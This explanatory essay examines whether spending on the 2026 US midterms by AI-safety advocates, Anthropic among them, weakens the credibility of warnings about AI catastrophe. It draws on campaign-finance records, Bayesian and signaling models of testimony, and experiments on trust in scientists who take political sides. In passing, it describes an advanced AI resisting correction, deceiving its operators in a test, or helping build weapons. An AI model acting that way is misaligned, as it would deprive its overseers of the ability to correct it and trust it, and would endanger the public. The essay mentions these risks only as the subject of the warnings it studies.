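# Does Electoral Spending Erode the Credibility of Warnings about AI Catastrophe?

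## Who warns of AI catastrophe, and who pays for campaigns?

A catastrophic-risk warning is a public claim that advanced artificial intelligence could cause mass death, loss of human control or harm on a similar scale. Academics, non-profit groups, AI company staff and some AI company leaders issue such warnings. Some of them also paid for election advertising before the November 2026 US midterms, competing with AI investors and executives who want light regulation. Critics argue that this spending makes the warnings less credible. Credibility here means how far an audience treats a source's statement as evidence that it is true, which depends on whether the audience thinks the source is competent and honest.

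### What the warnings claim

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the best-known warning, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the academics behind modern deep learning, signed it, as did the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

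People who warn of AI catastrophe argue that companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, and that nobody has a reliable method for making such a system pursue the goals its makers intended. A very capable system might resist correction if it had the wrong goals, or might help a malicious user build a weapon. Researchers disagree widely about how likely any of this is, and many think talk of extinction is misplaced. Still, the idea has spread well beyond computer science. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a study of money in politics by the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center, mentions in its opening pages that some insiders see a "non-remote possibility of the destruction of humankind."

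### How the money moves

US federal law limits contributions to candidates and bars corporations from making them. These restrictions do not apply to independent expenditures. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers the rules, defines an independent expenditure on its guidance page *Other filers* as spending on a message that expressly calls for the election or defeat of an identified candidate and is not coordinated with any candidate.

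A super PAC is a committee that exists to make such expenditures. According to the FEC's *Nonconnected PAC Operations, Part 1* (2026), it may take unlimited sums from corporations, unions, individuals and other committees as long as it gives up contributing to candidates. It must name its donors. It must also record the employer of anyone who gives more than $200, which makes the AI money fairly easy to trace. Transformer, a publication that covers AI politics, pulls new federal filings every six hours and groups donors who list employers such as Anthropic or OpenAI, according to its *About This Tracker*.

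The other common vehicle is the 501(c)(4) group, a type of non-profit named after a section of the tax code. It may lobby without limit, and it may campaign as long as campaigning is not its primary activity (Chung, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, 2025). It reports its large donors to the tax authorities but generally doesn't have to name them in public, which is why people often call its spending dark money.

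A donor can give to a 501(c)(4) group that then gives to a super PAC, and the super PAC's report lists the group as the donor. The big party committees routinely raise money this way. Issue One's *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting from secret donors* (2026) counted $197.7 million that the four main congressional super PACs took from allied non-profits between January 2025 and June 2026. Super PACs also give money to affiliates, so one network can run a committee for Democrats and another for Republicans.

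### Leading the Future

Industry-side groups back candidates who favor light or solely federal rules on AI. The largest, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. The other major donors are OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the political camps around AI, lists them at $25 million.

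The group says it fights policies that would hold back innovation, slow the spread of AI's benefits or give China the lead in AI, and the politicians behind those policies, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). In practice it mainly demands preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. The industry argues for preemption on the grounds that fifty different sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*).

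The founders may also have wanted to counter the warnings themselves. When the group launched, the *Washington Post* reported, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*, that it aimed "to quash a philosophical debate" within the tech industry about AI overpowering humanity. This is the newspaper's description, not the group's own, but if it is right, the argument over catastrophe was part of the campaign before the safety side had spent anything.

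Leading the Future works through Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. It copied its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. The blogger danieleth explains in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that the ads praise or attack a candidate over things voters already care about, such as health care or inflation, and never mention the industry's issue. The ads are meant to show politicians, rather than persuade voters about AI, that opposing the industry will hurt them in elections and supporting it will help.

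### Public First and the groups beside it

Safety-side groups back candidates who favor binding rules on advanced AI. The largest network among them formed a few months after Leading the Future, in direct response to it. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group with three affiliated super PACs. Public First is the lead committee, Jobs and Democracy backs Democrats, and Defending Our Values backs Republicans. According to Gage's summary, the network holds that advanced AI could be catastrophic, that the leading developers need binding rules now, and that both parties must take responsibility for the issue.

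Anthropic is Public First Action's best-known donor. Gage puts the company's gifts to the group at $40 million, and Sledge notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that they came with the condition that the money not go to elections. Citation Needed's tracker page *Public First* calls Anthropic the network's chief funder, which fits the publicly recorded gifts better than the total raised. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had given only its first $20 million, about a quarter of what the group said it had raised. Anthropic's employees and early investors may account for much of the rest, but outsiders cannot check.

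The second quarter of 2026 gives a good picture of the plumbing. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* went through the filings. The Public First super PAC raised about $3.4 million, much of it from Anthropic executives and staff, and passed $3.3 million on to Jobs and Democracy. Over the same three months Jobs and Democracy took in nearly $10 million from Public First Action. Roughly three of every four of those dollars therefore came through the non-profit, with no individual's name on them. (Leading the Future moved money sideways too, $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission.)

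Most tallies count two newer groups as safety-side, though their outlook differs from that of the other safety groups. Democratic organizers founded Guardrails Alliance, which gets its money from tech workers, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Gage calls this camp AI populists and says they believe that the problem is who controls AI. They want candidates to see the industry's money as a liability, and they want Democrats to lead the opposition to the industry. Both groups specialize in attacking candidates. Guardrails Alliance was small at midyear, with just under $400,000 in the bank.

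### Where warning and paying overlap

Some people both warn of AI catastrophe and pay for campaigns. Amodei, who signed the 2023 statement, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI and left in 2024 complaining that safety had come second to products, gave $400,000. Citation Needed's donor list attributes about $3.15 million in total to Anthropic employees. It also lists $250,000 under Google DeepMind and $500,000 under the University of California, presumably because a donor named the university as an employer. The combination is not new. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the crypto exchange FTX and funded work on AI risk, spent heavily on the 2022 campaigns.

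Many others who warn of AI catastrophe have stayed out of campaigns, some because the law requires it. As Chung explains, a charity under section 501(c)(3), the usual form for research and educational non-profits, may not take part in any election campaign. OpenAI's chief executive signed the extinction statement, but its president is among the top donors to the network that opposes the safety side.

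Some of the people who pay for campaigns hardly warn of catastrophe. A voter could follow everything the safety side puts out and hear very little about extinction. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together campaign against the political power of AI companies, and catastrophe is not central to their case. Even Public First's founders tend to raise other issues first. When the group announced its $80 million, Stewart spoke of protecting children, defending workers and keeping technology from China.

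This matters for credibility because a headline figure for "pro-safety" spending combines money from people with quite different messages. The spending could most directly taint the warnings of a much smaller group: Anthropic, its chief executive, and some dozens or hundreds of well-paid researchers. This group is also influential, since it includes the head of a leading developer.

### How much money

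Published totals range from about $70 million to more than $180 million. Most of the spread comes from counting different things.

| Figure | Who gives it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $72.3 million | Gage, from Transformer's tracker, to November 6 | Independent expenditures by AI-focused super PACs: $27.9 million industry-side, $44.4 million safety-side |
| $79 million | Stan, from the tracker Tech Influence Watch | AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats |
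| More than $80 million | Axios, June | What Public First Action said it had raised |
| More than $180 million | Campaign Legal Center, September | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups |

Another figure comes from Leading the Future, which announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives $250 million for crypto and AI together, of which crypto accounts for $170 million. The remaining $80 million or so agrees with the $79 million in the table, but it is not an independent check, because White runs Tech Influence Watch.

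Groups raise more than they spend on candidates because they also pay staff, lobby, run issue ads and save for the next cycle. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in hand. Adding up receipts carelessly can also count transfers between committees twice.

The $72.3 million looks like an undercount. Gage's own guide gives two figures for Leading the Future's spending on one Senate candidate in South Carolina, $3.2 million on the federal record and $4.8 million in press reports. Michigan Public cited a tally that put the network's spending at $23.5 million by late June, and Stan reports about $10 million more in the general election. Together, these come to well over the $27.9 million the tracker shows for the whole industry side. All of these counts also predate the reports on the last weeks of the campaign, which came out on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Trump's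 Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026).

Even so, the safety side seems to have had the advantage in direct federal spending. By the tracker's count, it outspent the industry side by more than half, though as late as the summer Axios had described it as far behind in fundraising. AI money also seems to have been a small part of the election. Political advertisers spent more than $12 billion over the cycle, according to *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026), so the AI super PACs' share was well under one percent. Their spending drew attention because they concentrated it. By Sledge's count, more than $21 million went into one House primary in Manhattan, for and against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law.

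### The charges, and the reply

Critics make three charges against people who both warn of AI catastrophe and spend on campaigns. The first is interest-group positioning, meaning that listeners treat a warning as one more lobby's talking point once its source finances candidates. Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, reacted this way on the night of the primary, when he told "the two big AI companies" that he would take his cues from neither (Fortune, 2026).

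The second charge is that campaign spending causes partisan sorting, in which opinion on an issue comes to line up with party membership. Campaign money ties a cause to the politicians who benefit from it, and critics fear that, as with climate change, half the country will reject warnings about AI because of who repeats them.

The third is regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it is meant to restrain. On this view, Anthropic funds campaigns for safety rules because it can afford to comply with them and its smaller rivals can't.

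Defenders of the spending reply that staying out would leave election spending to the industry side. Before Public First appeared, danieleth had expected the AI industry to dominate the politics of its own issues, much as the crypto industry had.

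## Should a warning count for less when its source funds candidates?

Critics who call a warning interest-group positioning infer from the speaker's campaign spending that the warning should count for less. This inference can be sound, depending on how much the listener was already relying on the speaker's word and what kind of people the listener thinks fund election campaigns.

### Taking someone's word

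Philosophers call a statement testimony when a hearer believes it because a speaker made it. Most of what people know comes from testimony, and in ordinary life relying on it works well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) gives the example of asking a stranger the way to a gas station. The hearer assumes that the stranger is competent and sincere, without asking how the stranger knows. According to the entry, hearers have special reason for doubt when an assertion is controversial or self-serving. A warning of AI catastrophe is controversial, and campaign spending can make it look self-serving too.

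Evidence that a listener can check doesn't depend on the speaker's character. If an AI company publishes a test in which a model deceives its operators, along with everything needed to repeat it, a researcher at a rival company can run the test again, and the result won't depend on which candidates the first company's staff support. But if the company reports only that an unreleased model has alarmed its own engineers, outsiders have only its word to go on, so its motives matter a great deal.

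Most listeners can't rerun an expert's analysis. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between experts who disagree. He calls a statement esoteric if only specialists can assess it and exoteric if outsiders can. The important steps in an expert's argument are usually esoteric, so even when the argument is fully published, voters must rely partly on the testimony of someone who can vouch for the technical parts.

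Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records. He thinks track records may be the best of them. Ordinary people can't predict an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Warnings of catastrophic risk are hard to check this way. People can often check smaller predictions about what AI systems will be able to do, but nobody can confirm the main one until it is too late for the answer to be useful. Listeners therefore tend to rely more on the other kinds of evidence, and a speaker's interests are among the easiest to find out.

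It is also legitimate to consider a source's interests. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The company-funded researchers needn't have lied, because interests can distort the judgment of sincere people and sponsors can choose which studies to pay for. So once others have repeated a result, a source's motive has hardly any bearing on whether the result is correct, but it still bears on whether the result is typical.

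A skeptical audience can partly correct for this selection. *Informational Lobbying and Competition for Access* (Cotton, 2007) draws on Paul Milgrom and John Roberts's result that a group with checkable evidence will generally disclose it unless that evidence is the worst possible, because the listener treats silence as bad news. But this works only if the listener knows that the group has evidence, and outsiders often don't know which tests an AI company has run.

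### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives how strongly a listener should believe a claim after new evidence, based on how strongly they believed it before and how likely that evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that the risk from advanced AI is serious. A sincere source would warn with probability 0.9 if the risk is serious and 0.2 if it isn't. An interested source gains from alarm and would warn with probability 0.9 either way. The listener thinks there is a 20% chance that this source is interested.

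If the risk is serious, the chance of hearing a warning is 0.9, whichever kind of source it is. If the risk isn't serious, the chance is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34. After the warning, the listener's belief should therefore be

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.34) = 0.27 / 0.508, or about 53%.

Then the listener learns that the source spends money on elections. If interested sources are six times as likely as sincere ones to spend, the odds that the source is interested rise from 1:4 to 6:4, a probability of 0.6. The chance of a false alarm rises to 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.62, and the same warning now justifies a belief of only 38%. If instead sincere sources are five times as likely as interested ones to spend, the odds fall to 1:20, a probability of about 0.05, and the warning justifies a belief of 62%.

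| What the listener assumes about spending | Chance that the source is interested | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Interested sources are six times as likely to spend | 60% | 38% |
| Both kinds are equally likely to spend | 20% | 53% |
| Sincere sources are five times as likely to spend | 5% | 62% |

The effect depends entirely on who the listener thinks is likelier to spend. Anyone who finds it obvious that campaign money damages a warning is assuming something like the top row. That assumption about donors may well be right, since many Americans associate political money with companies protecting their profits, but it needs its own support. Plenty of people also give because they care about a cause.

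In this example, belief never drops below the original 30%, even if the listener becomes certain that the source is interested. Complete distrust makes the warning worthless, but it doesn't turn the warning into evidence that AI is safe. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare two standard models of unreliable sources. In Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's model, an unreliable source is a randomizer, whose reports don't depend on the truth. The interested source above is a randomizer that leans heavily toward warning. In Erik Olsson's model, a listener can also conclude that a source is systematically wrong, and then its warning counts as evidence against the danger. A voter who thinks "if that company is for it, I'm against it" is reasoning this way. Merdes and colleagues point out that if systematic liars are rare, a listener who ignores that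 possibility may end up with more accurate beliefs.

Even before any news about money, a warning should make the listener a little more suspicious of its source, because interested sources warn more often than sincere ones. In the example, hearing the warning raises the chance that the source is interested from 20% to 35%. If the listener initially saw only a 5% chance of serious risk, the chance that the source is interested rises to 49%.

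*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) illustrates the same effect with text messages. A request for money from a family member makes people worry about the relative, but the same request from an acquaintance makes them suspect a scam, because a scammer would send it whether or not anyone needed money. Experiments suggest that people reason roughly this way. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) found that an unexpected claim also changes trust in the person making it. *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) found that people's ratings of expert-backed claims broadly matched a Bayesian model.

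People who already find AI catastrophe far-fetched will therefore be the quickest to see a financial motive behind the warnings. This doesn't make them unreasonable, but their reaction to the donations partly reflects their earlier view of the risk, so it is weak evidence of how the donations affect anyone else.

### Other people's warnings

Most listeners hear more than one source. Suppose the listener at 38% now hears a second warning from someone who is certainly sincere and reached the conclusion independently. Belief rises to 74%. Without the campaign spending, it would have risen from 53% to 84%. The spending still lowers belief by 10 points, but the second warning raises it well above the 53% it would have reached with no spending and only the first warning.

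A second person's agreement supports a warning only if it is independent, meaning that they would have been less likely to agree if the warning were wrong. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Ten such followers add no support to the guru's opinion. The signatories of the 2023 extinction statement are partly independent of one another. They include academics and rival executives with quite different interests, but many of them know each other and read the same research.

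Donations from Anthropic's circle give little reason to discount warnings from an academic who has no part in them. But listeners who don't make that distinction may treat "AI safety people" as one group and discount all their warnings, which would be a much larger loss than discounting only the donors' warnings.

The discount should also apply to the other side. Investors and executives who call the warnings overblown also finance candidates, and they would lose money if strict rules passed. Goldman concedes that both experts in a dispute often have compromising interests. The philosopher Guerrero uses the term "strategic expertise" for situations where all the available experts may have interests of their own. A listener who distrusts everyone equally is left with the original 30% and whatever evidence can be checked.

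### When paying makes a claim more believable

Economists call claims cheap talk when they cost nothing to make and the listener can't verify them. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk conveys less information as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge. A costly signal is an action whose cost is worth bearing only for someone whose claim is true. A difficult degree, the classic example, can show an employer that a worker is able even if the course taught nothing useful.

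Two models from 1995, one by David Austen-Smith and one by Susanne Lohmann, treat political contributions as costly signals. As Cotton explains them, an interest group has private information about a policy, and the legislator can't check it. The group will say the information is favorable whether or not it is. But the group gains more from the policy when the information really is favorable, so it is willing to pay more to get its way. The legislator can therefore believe only groups that make a large enough contribution.

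Suppose a law would be worth $10 million to a group if its claim is true and $4 million if it is false. If the legislator believes only groups that give at least $5 million, a group with a true claim will pay and a group with a false one won't. The legislator can then learn the truth from the payment, even though the group's words alone would not be credible. In Lohmann's version, only groups whose interests conflict with those of the legislator's constituents have to pay to be believed. The need to pay therefore suggests that legislators had reason to doubt the group, which is a little awkward for anyone who hopes to gain credibility by donating.

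The mechanism works only if being believed is worth more to the donor when the claim is true. That condition holds for someone who only wants to prevent a catastrophe. If advanced AI poses no such danger, the $400,000 that Jan Leike gave to the Public First super PAC bought nothing that a person with that motive would want. The condition fails for a company that would profit from rules that burden its rivals, because those rules would be just as profitable if the danger were imaginary. If the $4 million in the example were $10 million, no minimum contribution could separate true claims from false ones. How much Anthropic stands to gain is a question about regulatory capture, but even a suspicion of gain weakens the signal.

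The cost must also be large for the donor. A $1 million gift would be an enormous sacrifice for most researchers but a modest one for the head of a leading AI company. Cotton shows that a politician who knows how rich each group is can allow for this by treating a given sum from a rich group as weaker evidence than the same sum from a poor one. When the politician can't observe wealth, rich groups gain an advantage.

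For a contribution to show that its donor is sincere, people also have to know who gave it. Much of the money Jobs and Democracy received was anonymous, so it can help a candidate win but can't show that the donors are sincere. Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action are public knowledge, but they are poor examples of the contributions in these models because they reportedly can't be used for elections.

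A companion paper, *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (Lohmann 1995), applies the same idea to collective action. In its model, policymakers learn from how many people take part and how many stay away. On this account, many modest gifts from individual researchers could be more informative than one large gift from their employer. Abstention is harder to interpret in the case of AI because the law bars charities from taking part in campaigns, whatever they think of the danger.

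Signaling models have trouble explaining ordinary lobbying, too. Austen-Smith (1995), in *Campaign Contributions and Access*, noticed that if legislators know what donors want, the theory predicts larger contributions to legislators who disagree with the donor, but in practice groups give more to those who agree with them. Austen-Smith therefore assumed that legislators are unsure what donors want, so that a contribution reveals the donor's preferences. Cotton finds this assumption unreasonable, and it fits AI super PACs poorly because their aims are well known.

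The safety side's support for Alex Bores is a good example. He co-authored an AI safety law and hardly needed persuading that the risk was real, so the support looks like simple help for an ally. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, describe lobbying itself in similar terms, as a grant of policy information, political intelligence and labor to carefully chosen legislators. If they are right, a legislator learns little about whether a warning is true from seeing its source help an ally.

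Cotton's own model is more promising for the safety side. Contributions buy a meeting where the group presents evidence that the politician can verify. Groups with strong evidence bid more because they have more to gain from showing it, so the politician can judge even the groups that didn't get a meeting by the size of their bids. But this only works because the politician examines some of the evidence, since groups would otherwise have no reason to pay.

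### Speaking against one's interest

Psychologists have studied how people react when a speaker's position does or doesn't match what they expected from the speaker's interests. In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken published the experiment that best fits this case, and Wood (1978) describes it in detail in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*.

Participants read about a company that was polluting a river in a small town. The company could change its waste disposal quickly, at some financial risk, or slowly, at the risk of ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favor of the environment. Some participants learned that the lawyer had past ties to industry, and others learned of past ties to environmental groups. The experimenters also varied the audience, which was either company workers or a mix of environmentalists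 and businesspeople who depended on tourism.

The lawyer was less persuasive when the speech fitted expectations. When the lawyer had an environmentalist background, participants suspected what Wood calls a knowledge bias: they thought the lawyer was sincere but that past commitments had distorted the lawyer's view of the facts. When the audience was sympathetic, they suspected a reporting bias and thought the lawyer was insincerely telling people what they wanted to hear. A speech that went against the lawyer's background or audience was more convincing, because the strength of the case seemed the most likely reason for giving it.

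An executive who warns that the company's own product could kill people seems to be speaking against the company's interest, which makes the warning more believable. This probably made the 2023 statement more credible, though some people were skeptical because calling a product powerful enough to threaten humanity can also attract investors. Campaign spending can weaken this credibility. Once a company backs politicians who promise the rules it asked for, listeners can explain its warnings without assuming the danger is real.

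A speaker who loses this advantage can still persuade people. Wood mentions an earlier experiment by Gary Koeske and William Crano in which a speaker who said the expected thing lost a little credibility but persuaded people as well as one about whom they had no expectations. Wood also suggests that speaking against interest may not help if the message is too far from what listeners already believe, because they may refuse to accept that the facts could have led the speaker to say it. A warning of extinction is very far from what most people believe.

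The defense that donors back their warnings with their own money addresses only one of the two biases. A large personal donation is good evidence that the donor believes the warning, so it reduces the suspicion of reporting bias. But it doesn't reduce the suspicion of knowledge bias, and may strengthen it. In the Bayesian example, the "sincere" source is one that would probably have stayed silent if the risk weren't serious. A zealot who would warn regardless belongs with the interested sources, however honest. So even if donors are earnest, their spending raises credibility only if such spending is more common among people whose views follow the evidence than among zealots.

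Experts may have the most to lose from looking biased. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, had people estimate the value of used cars from the standard guide price and the opinion of someone who had inspected the car. The inspectors varied in mechanical skill, and each was a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller, or neutral. An inspector's bias affected the estimates more when the inspector was an expert. In the model that best explained this, people first correct the opinion for bias and then weight it by the inspector's expertise.

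Suppose the guide price is $500, a friend of the seller says $700, and the listener takes $100 off the friend's figure to allow for the friendship. If the friend is a skilled mechanic, and the listener weights the friend's view and the guide price 3 to 2, the discount lowers the listener's estimate from $620 to $560. If the friend is an amateur and the weights are 1 to 2, the estimate falls only from $567 to $533. Even after the discount, the mechanic raises the estimate further above the guide price than the amateur does. If warnings about AI work the same way, a leading researcher who appears partisan loses more influence than a celebrity would, but still has more left.

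### Who is listening

**Voters** are the least able to check a technical claim and have the least reason to try. Chaiken (1980) distinguishes people who work through a message's arguments from people who rely on simple cues, such as who the speaker is. Wood expected listeners to rely on such cues when a topic doesn't involve them much. That makes voters the audience most susceptible to a cue like "funded by an AI company," though often it won't reach them. The super PACs have bland names and their ads are mostly about other subjects, so voters tend to learn about the donors from news coverage or an opponent's attacks. The effect may also fade. Hovland and Weiss (1951) discuss the hypothesis that people who distrust a speaker's motives discount the message at first, but later remember the message better than their reason for doubting it. Surveys and field studies have directly tested whether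 experts lose the public's trust by taking political sides, but on other issues.

Legislators usually know who is spending and why, and they hear from paid advocates every day. They can also ask staff or outside experts to check a claim. Rasmusen (1993) models a politician who can either investigate independently or skip the investigation and treat the lobbying itself as a sign of the lobbyist's conviction. The politician investigates only some of the time, and a donor's motive matters less when he does. But a legislator can also support a bill out of fear of hostile ads without believing the warning behind it, and this influence shouldn't be mistaken for credibility. It may be less common than people think, since Ansolabehere and de Figueiredo found that only about one in four earlier studies supported the popular idea that contributions buy legislators' votes.

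**Journalists** matter because they decide what the other audiences hear. Goldman observes that laypeople often get an expert's view from a press account that leaves out most of the supporting argument. Readers are left with little more than the expert's word, and a reporter who follows normal practice will mention the expert's financial and political ties next to it. A researcher who donates can therefore appear in print as an interested party whose quote needs a reply from the other side, rather than as an independent expert, even when the reporter finds the argument convincing.

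Fellow experts have the least need to consider a source's motives, because they can read the paper, look for mistakes and repeat the experiment. They can also judge a colleague by how often that colleague has been right about things they themselves know about, which Goldman, following Philip Kitcher, calls direct calibration. But expertise doesn't give outsiders access to unpublished work. When an AI company describes the behavior of a model that only its own staff can use, a professor of computer science has to take its word much as a voter does, and has the same reason to consider the company's motives.

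## Do scientists and other experts lose trust when they take political sides?

How campaign spending affects a warning's credibility depends on what listeners think the spending means, which only evidence about real people can settle. The closest evidence comes from research on scientists. Since about 2014, researchers have shown thousands of Americans a scientist or a journal arguing for a policy, joining a protest or backing a candidate, and then measured trust. Scientists usually lose little trust when they argue for a policy, but they can lose a great deal when they side with a party, mostly among supporters of the other party.

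### Arguing for a policy

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known experiment, which one of his co-authors described in The Conversation. They invented a climate scientist called Dave Wilson and had participants (1,235 of them, according to IFLScience) read his biography and a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about his work. The post came in six versions. In the mildest, Wilson discussed recent evidence on climate change. In three others, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, he described the risks, weighed two policies, or urged action without saying what kind. In the last two, he argued for either limits on carbon emissions from coal-fired power plants or more nuclear power.

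Only the nuclear post noticeably lowered Wilson's credibility. In the coal post he called for restrictions on a major industry, and readers trusted him about as much as when he only reported evidence. But participants rated all the posts as more scientific than political, so the experiment can't show how readers would have reacted if he had taken a party's side. Conservatives also found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything, so some of the distrust that people blame on advocacy may have been there already.

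A later experiment by some of the same researchers suggests why nuclear power was the exception. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) again used Wilson, this time as the writer of a *USA Today* op-ed on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Each of 2,453 American adults read one op-ed. Some versions only described the danger, while others also proposed a law that was either mild or likely to divide people. For flu, the mild proposal was to post signs about hand washing, and the divisive one was to require yearly flu shots for all Americans.

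Calling for compulsory flu shots lowered Wilson's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale. None of the other seven proposals did clear damage, and three of them raised his credibility by between 0.26 and 0.29 points. One of those three was a divisive proposal on severe weather. On climate change, the mild proposal helped and the divisive one made no difference. (Because of a programming error, the answer scale had eight buttons but only seven labels, so small differences deserve some caution.)

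Participants also rated persuading people as Wilson's strongest motive and self-promotion as his weakest, yet on average they placed him well above the middle of the credibility scale. People can evidently notice that an expert wants to change their minds without holding it against him. Whether they thought he wanted to serve the public mattered more, and it helped explain how a proposal changed his credibility. But Wilson had nothing obvious to gain from any of these laws, while an AI company that asks for rules on its own industry might.

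These results are somewhat reassuring for academics who argue for mandatory safety tests on advanced AI, as long as their audience doesn't strongly dislike the particular rule.

### Endorsing a candidate

In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment from the following summer on how learning about the endorsement affected people's trust. Half of the 4,260 Americans in the sample read a summary of the endorsement, with a screenshot and a link, while the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang compared the answers of the 3,885 people who preferred Biden or Donald Trump.

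Among Trump supporters, belief that *Nature* gives well-informed advice fell by 0.85 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the bottom fifth. Their belief that the journal is unbiased fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Biden supporters thought *Nature* slightly better informed than before, by 0.11, and their view of its impartiality didn't clearly change. In an audience split evenly between the two camps, the journal's reputation for being well informed would fall by about 0.37 standard deviations.

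The loss of trust also showed in people's choice of sources. Zhang offered participants articles from several sources on how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants. Among Trump supporters who hadn't seen the endorsement, 37% asked for *Nature*'s article, and the share was 14 percentage points lower among those who had. This was during the Delta wave, when people had good reason to want accurate information about vaccines.

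Participants' opinions of the two candidates hardly changed. Zhang concludes that such endorsements may have "substantial downsides and little upside." Campaign spending could help a candidate in a way that *Nature*'s editorial couldn't, because donors pay for advertising and don't rely on their own prestige to change votes. But that wouldn't reduce the risk to the donors' credibility.

To test whether Trump supporters were simply annoyed to see politics mentioned, Zhang asked everyone beforehand how likely they thought it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Trump supporters who thought it not at all likely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had happened. Annoyance should have affected both groups about equally, so the difference suggests that people were drawing conclusions about the journal from new information, much as the listener does in the Bayesian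 example.

Zhang acknowledges the experiment's limits. It shows that an endorsement can reduce trust this much among people who learn of it, but most Americans never read *Nature*'s editorials. Nobody checked later whether the effect lasted. The message also combined the endorsement with sharp criticism of Trump's handling of the pandemic, and the criticism alone might have reduced trust in the journal somewhat.

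Individual scientists who show their politics also lose credibility. For *Politicized Scientists* (2025), Alabrese, Capozza and Garg asked 1,700 Americans to rate fictional academics whose profiles included political posts based on real tweets. People found strongly Republican scientists 39% less credible than neutral ones, and strongly Democratic scientists 11% less credible. The drop was 9% for moderate Republicans and 7% for moderate Democrats. A second sample of 2,000 people produced the same main results.

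The averages combine very different responses from Democrats and Republicans. Democrats trusted neutral and Democratic-leaning scientists about equally, and trusted only Republican-leaning ones less. Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican scientists. They trusted the most conservative scientists somewhat less, and Democratic-leaning ones even less.

Alabrese and colleagues also tested 135 journalists, who found Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones and were 40% less likely to include their opinion pieces in a newsletter. For Democratic scientists the penalties were too small to distinguish from zero, probably because so many of the journalists were liberal. Conservative journalists penalized Democratic scientists about as much as liberal journalists penalized Republican ones. How much credibility an expert loses with the press therefore depends a good deal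 on the journalists' own politics.

Scientists seem to know about the penalty but overestimate it. The 128 scientists the team surveyed expected a bigger loss than the experiment found. Some experts may be keeping quiet because they overestimate the risk to their reputations.

In another part of the same project, the researchers compared economists who shared politically charged research with economists who shared research on other subjects. Republicans trusted economists less when the research leaned away from their views, even if the economist gave no sign of supporting a party. If people come to associate a subject with one party, even a scientist who stays neutral can lose trust by working on it.

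### Marching and getting arrested

Protest is harder to classify because a march can be about a policy, a party or both. Motta (2018), in *The Polarizing Effect of the March for Science on Attitudes toward Scientists*, surveyed people online three days before the March for Science rallies of April 2017 and again two days after. Liberals' views of scientists became more favorable and conservatives' became less favorable, while attitudes toward scientific research barely changed.

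One aim of the march was to show that science is nonpartisan. Conservatives evidently didn't take it that way, perhaps because it resembled the marches against Trump that spring. Bipartisan organizers of AI campaigns might worry that their efforts will also be seen as partisan. Still, Motta's result is weaker evidence of cause than a randomized experiment would be, because a survey before and after an event can't fully separate the event's effect from that of other news that week.

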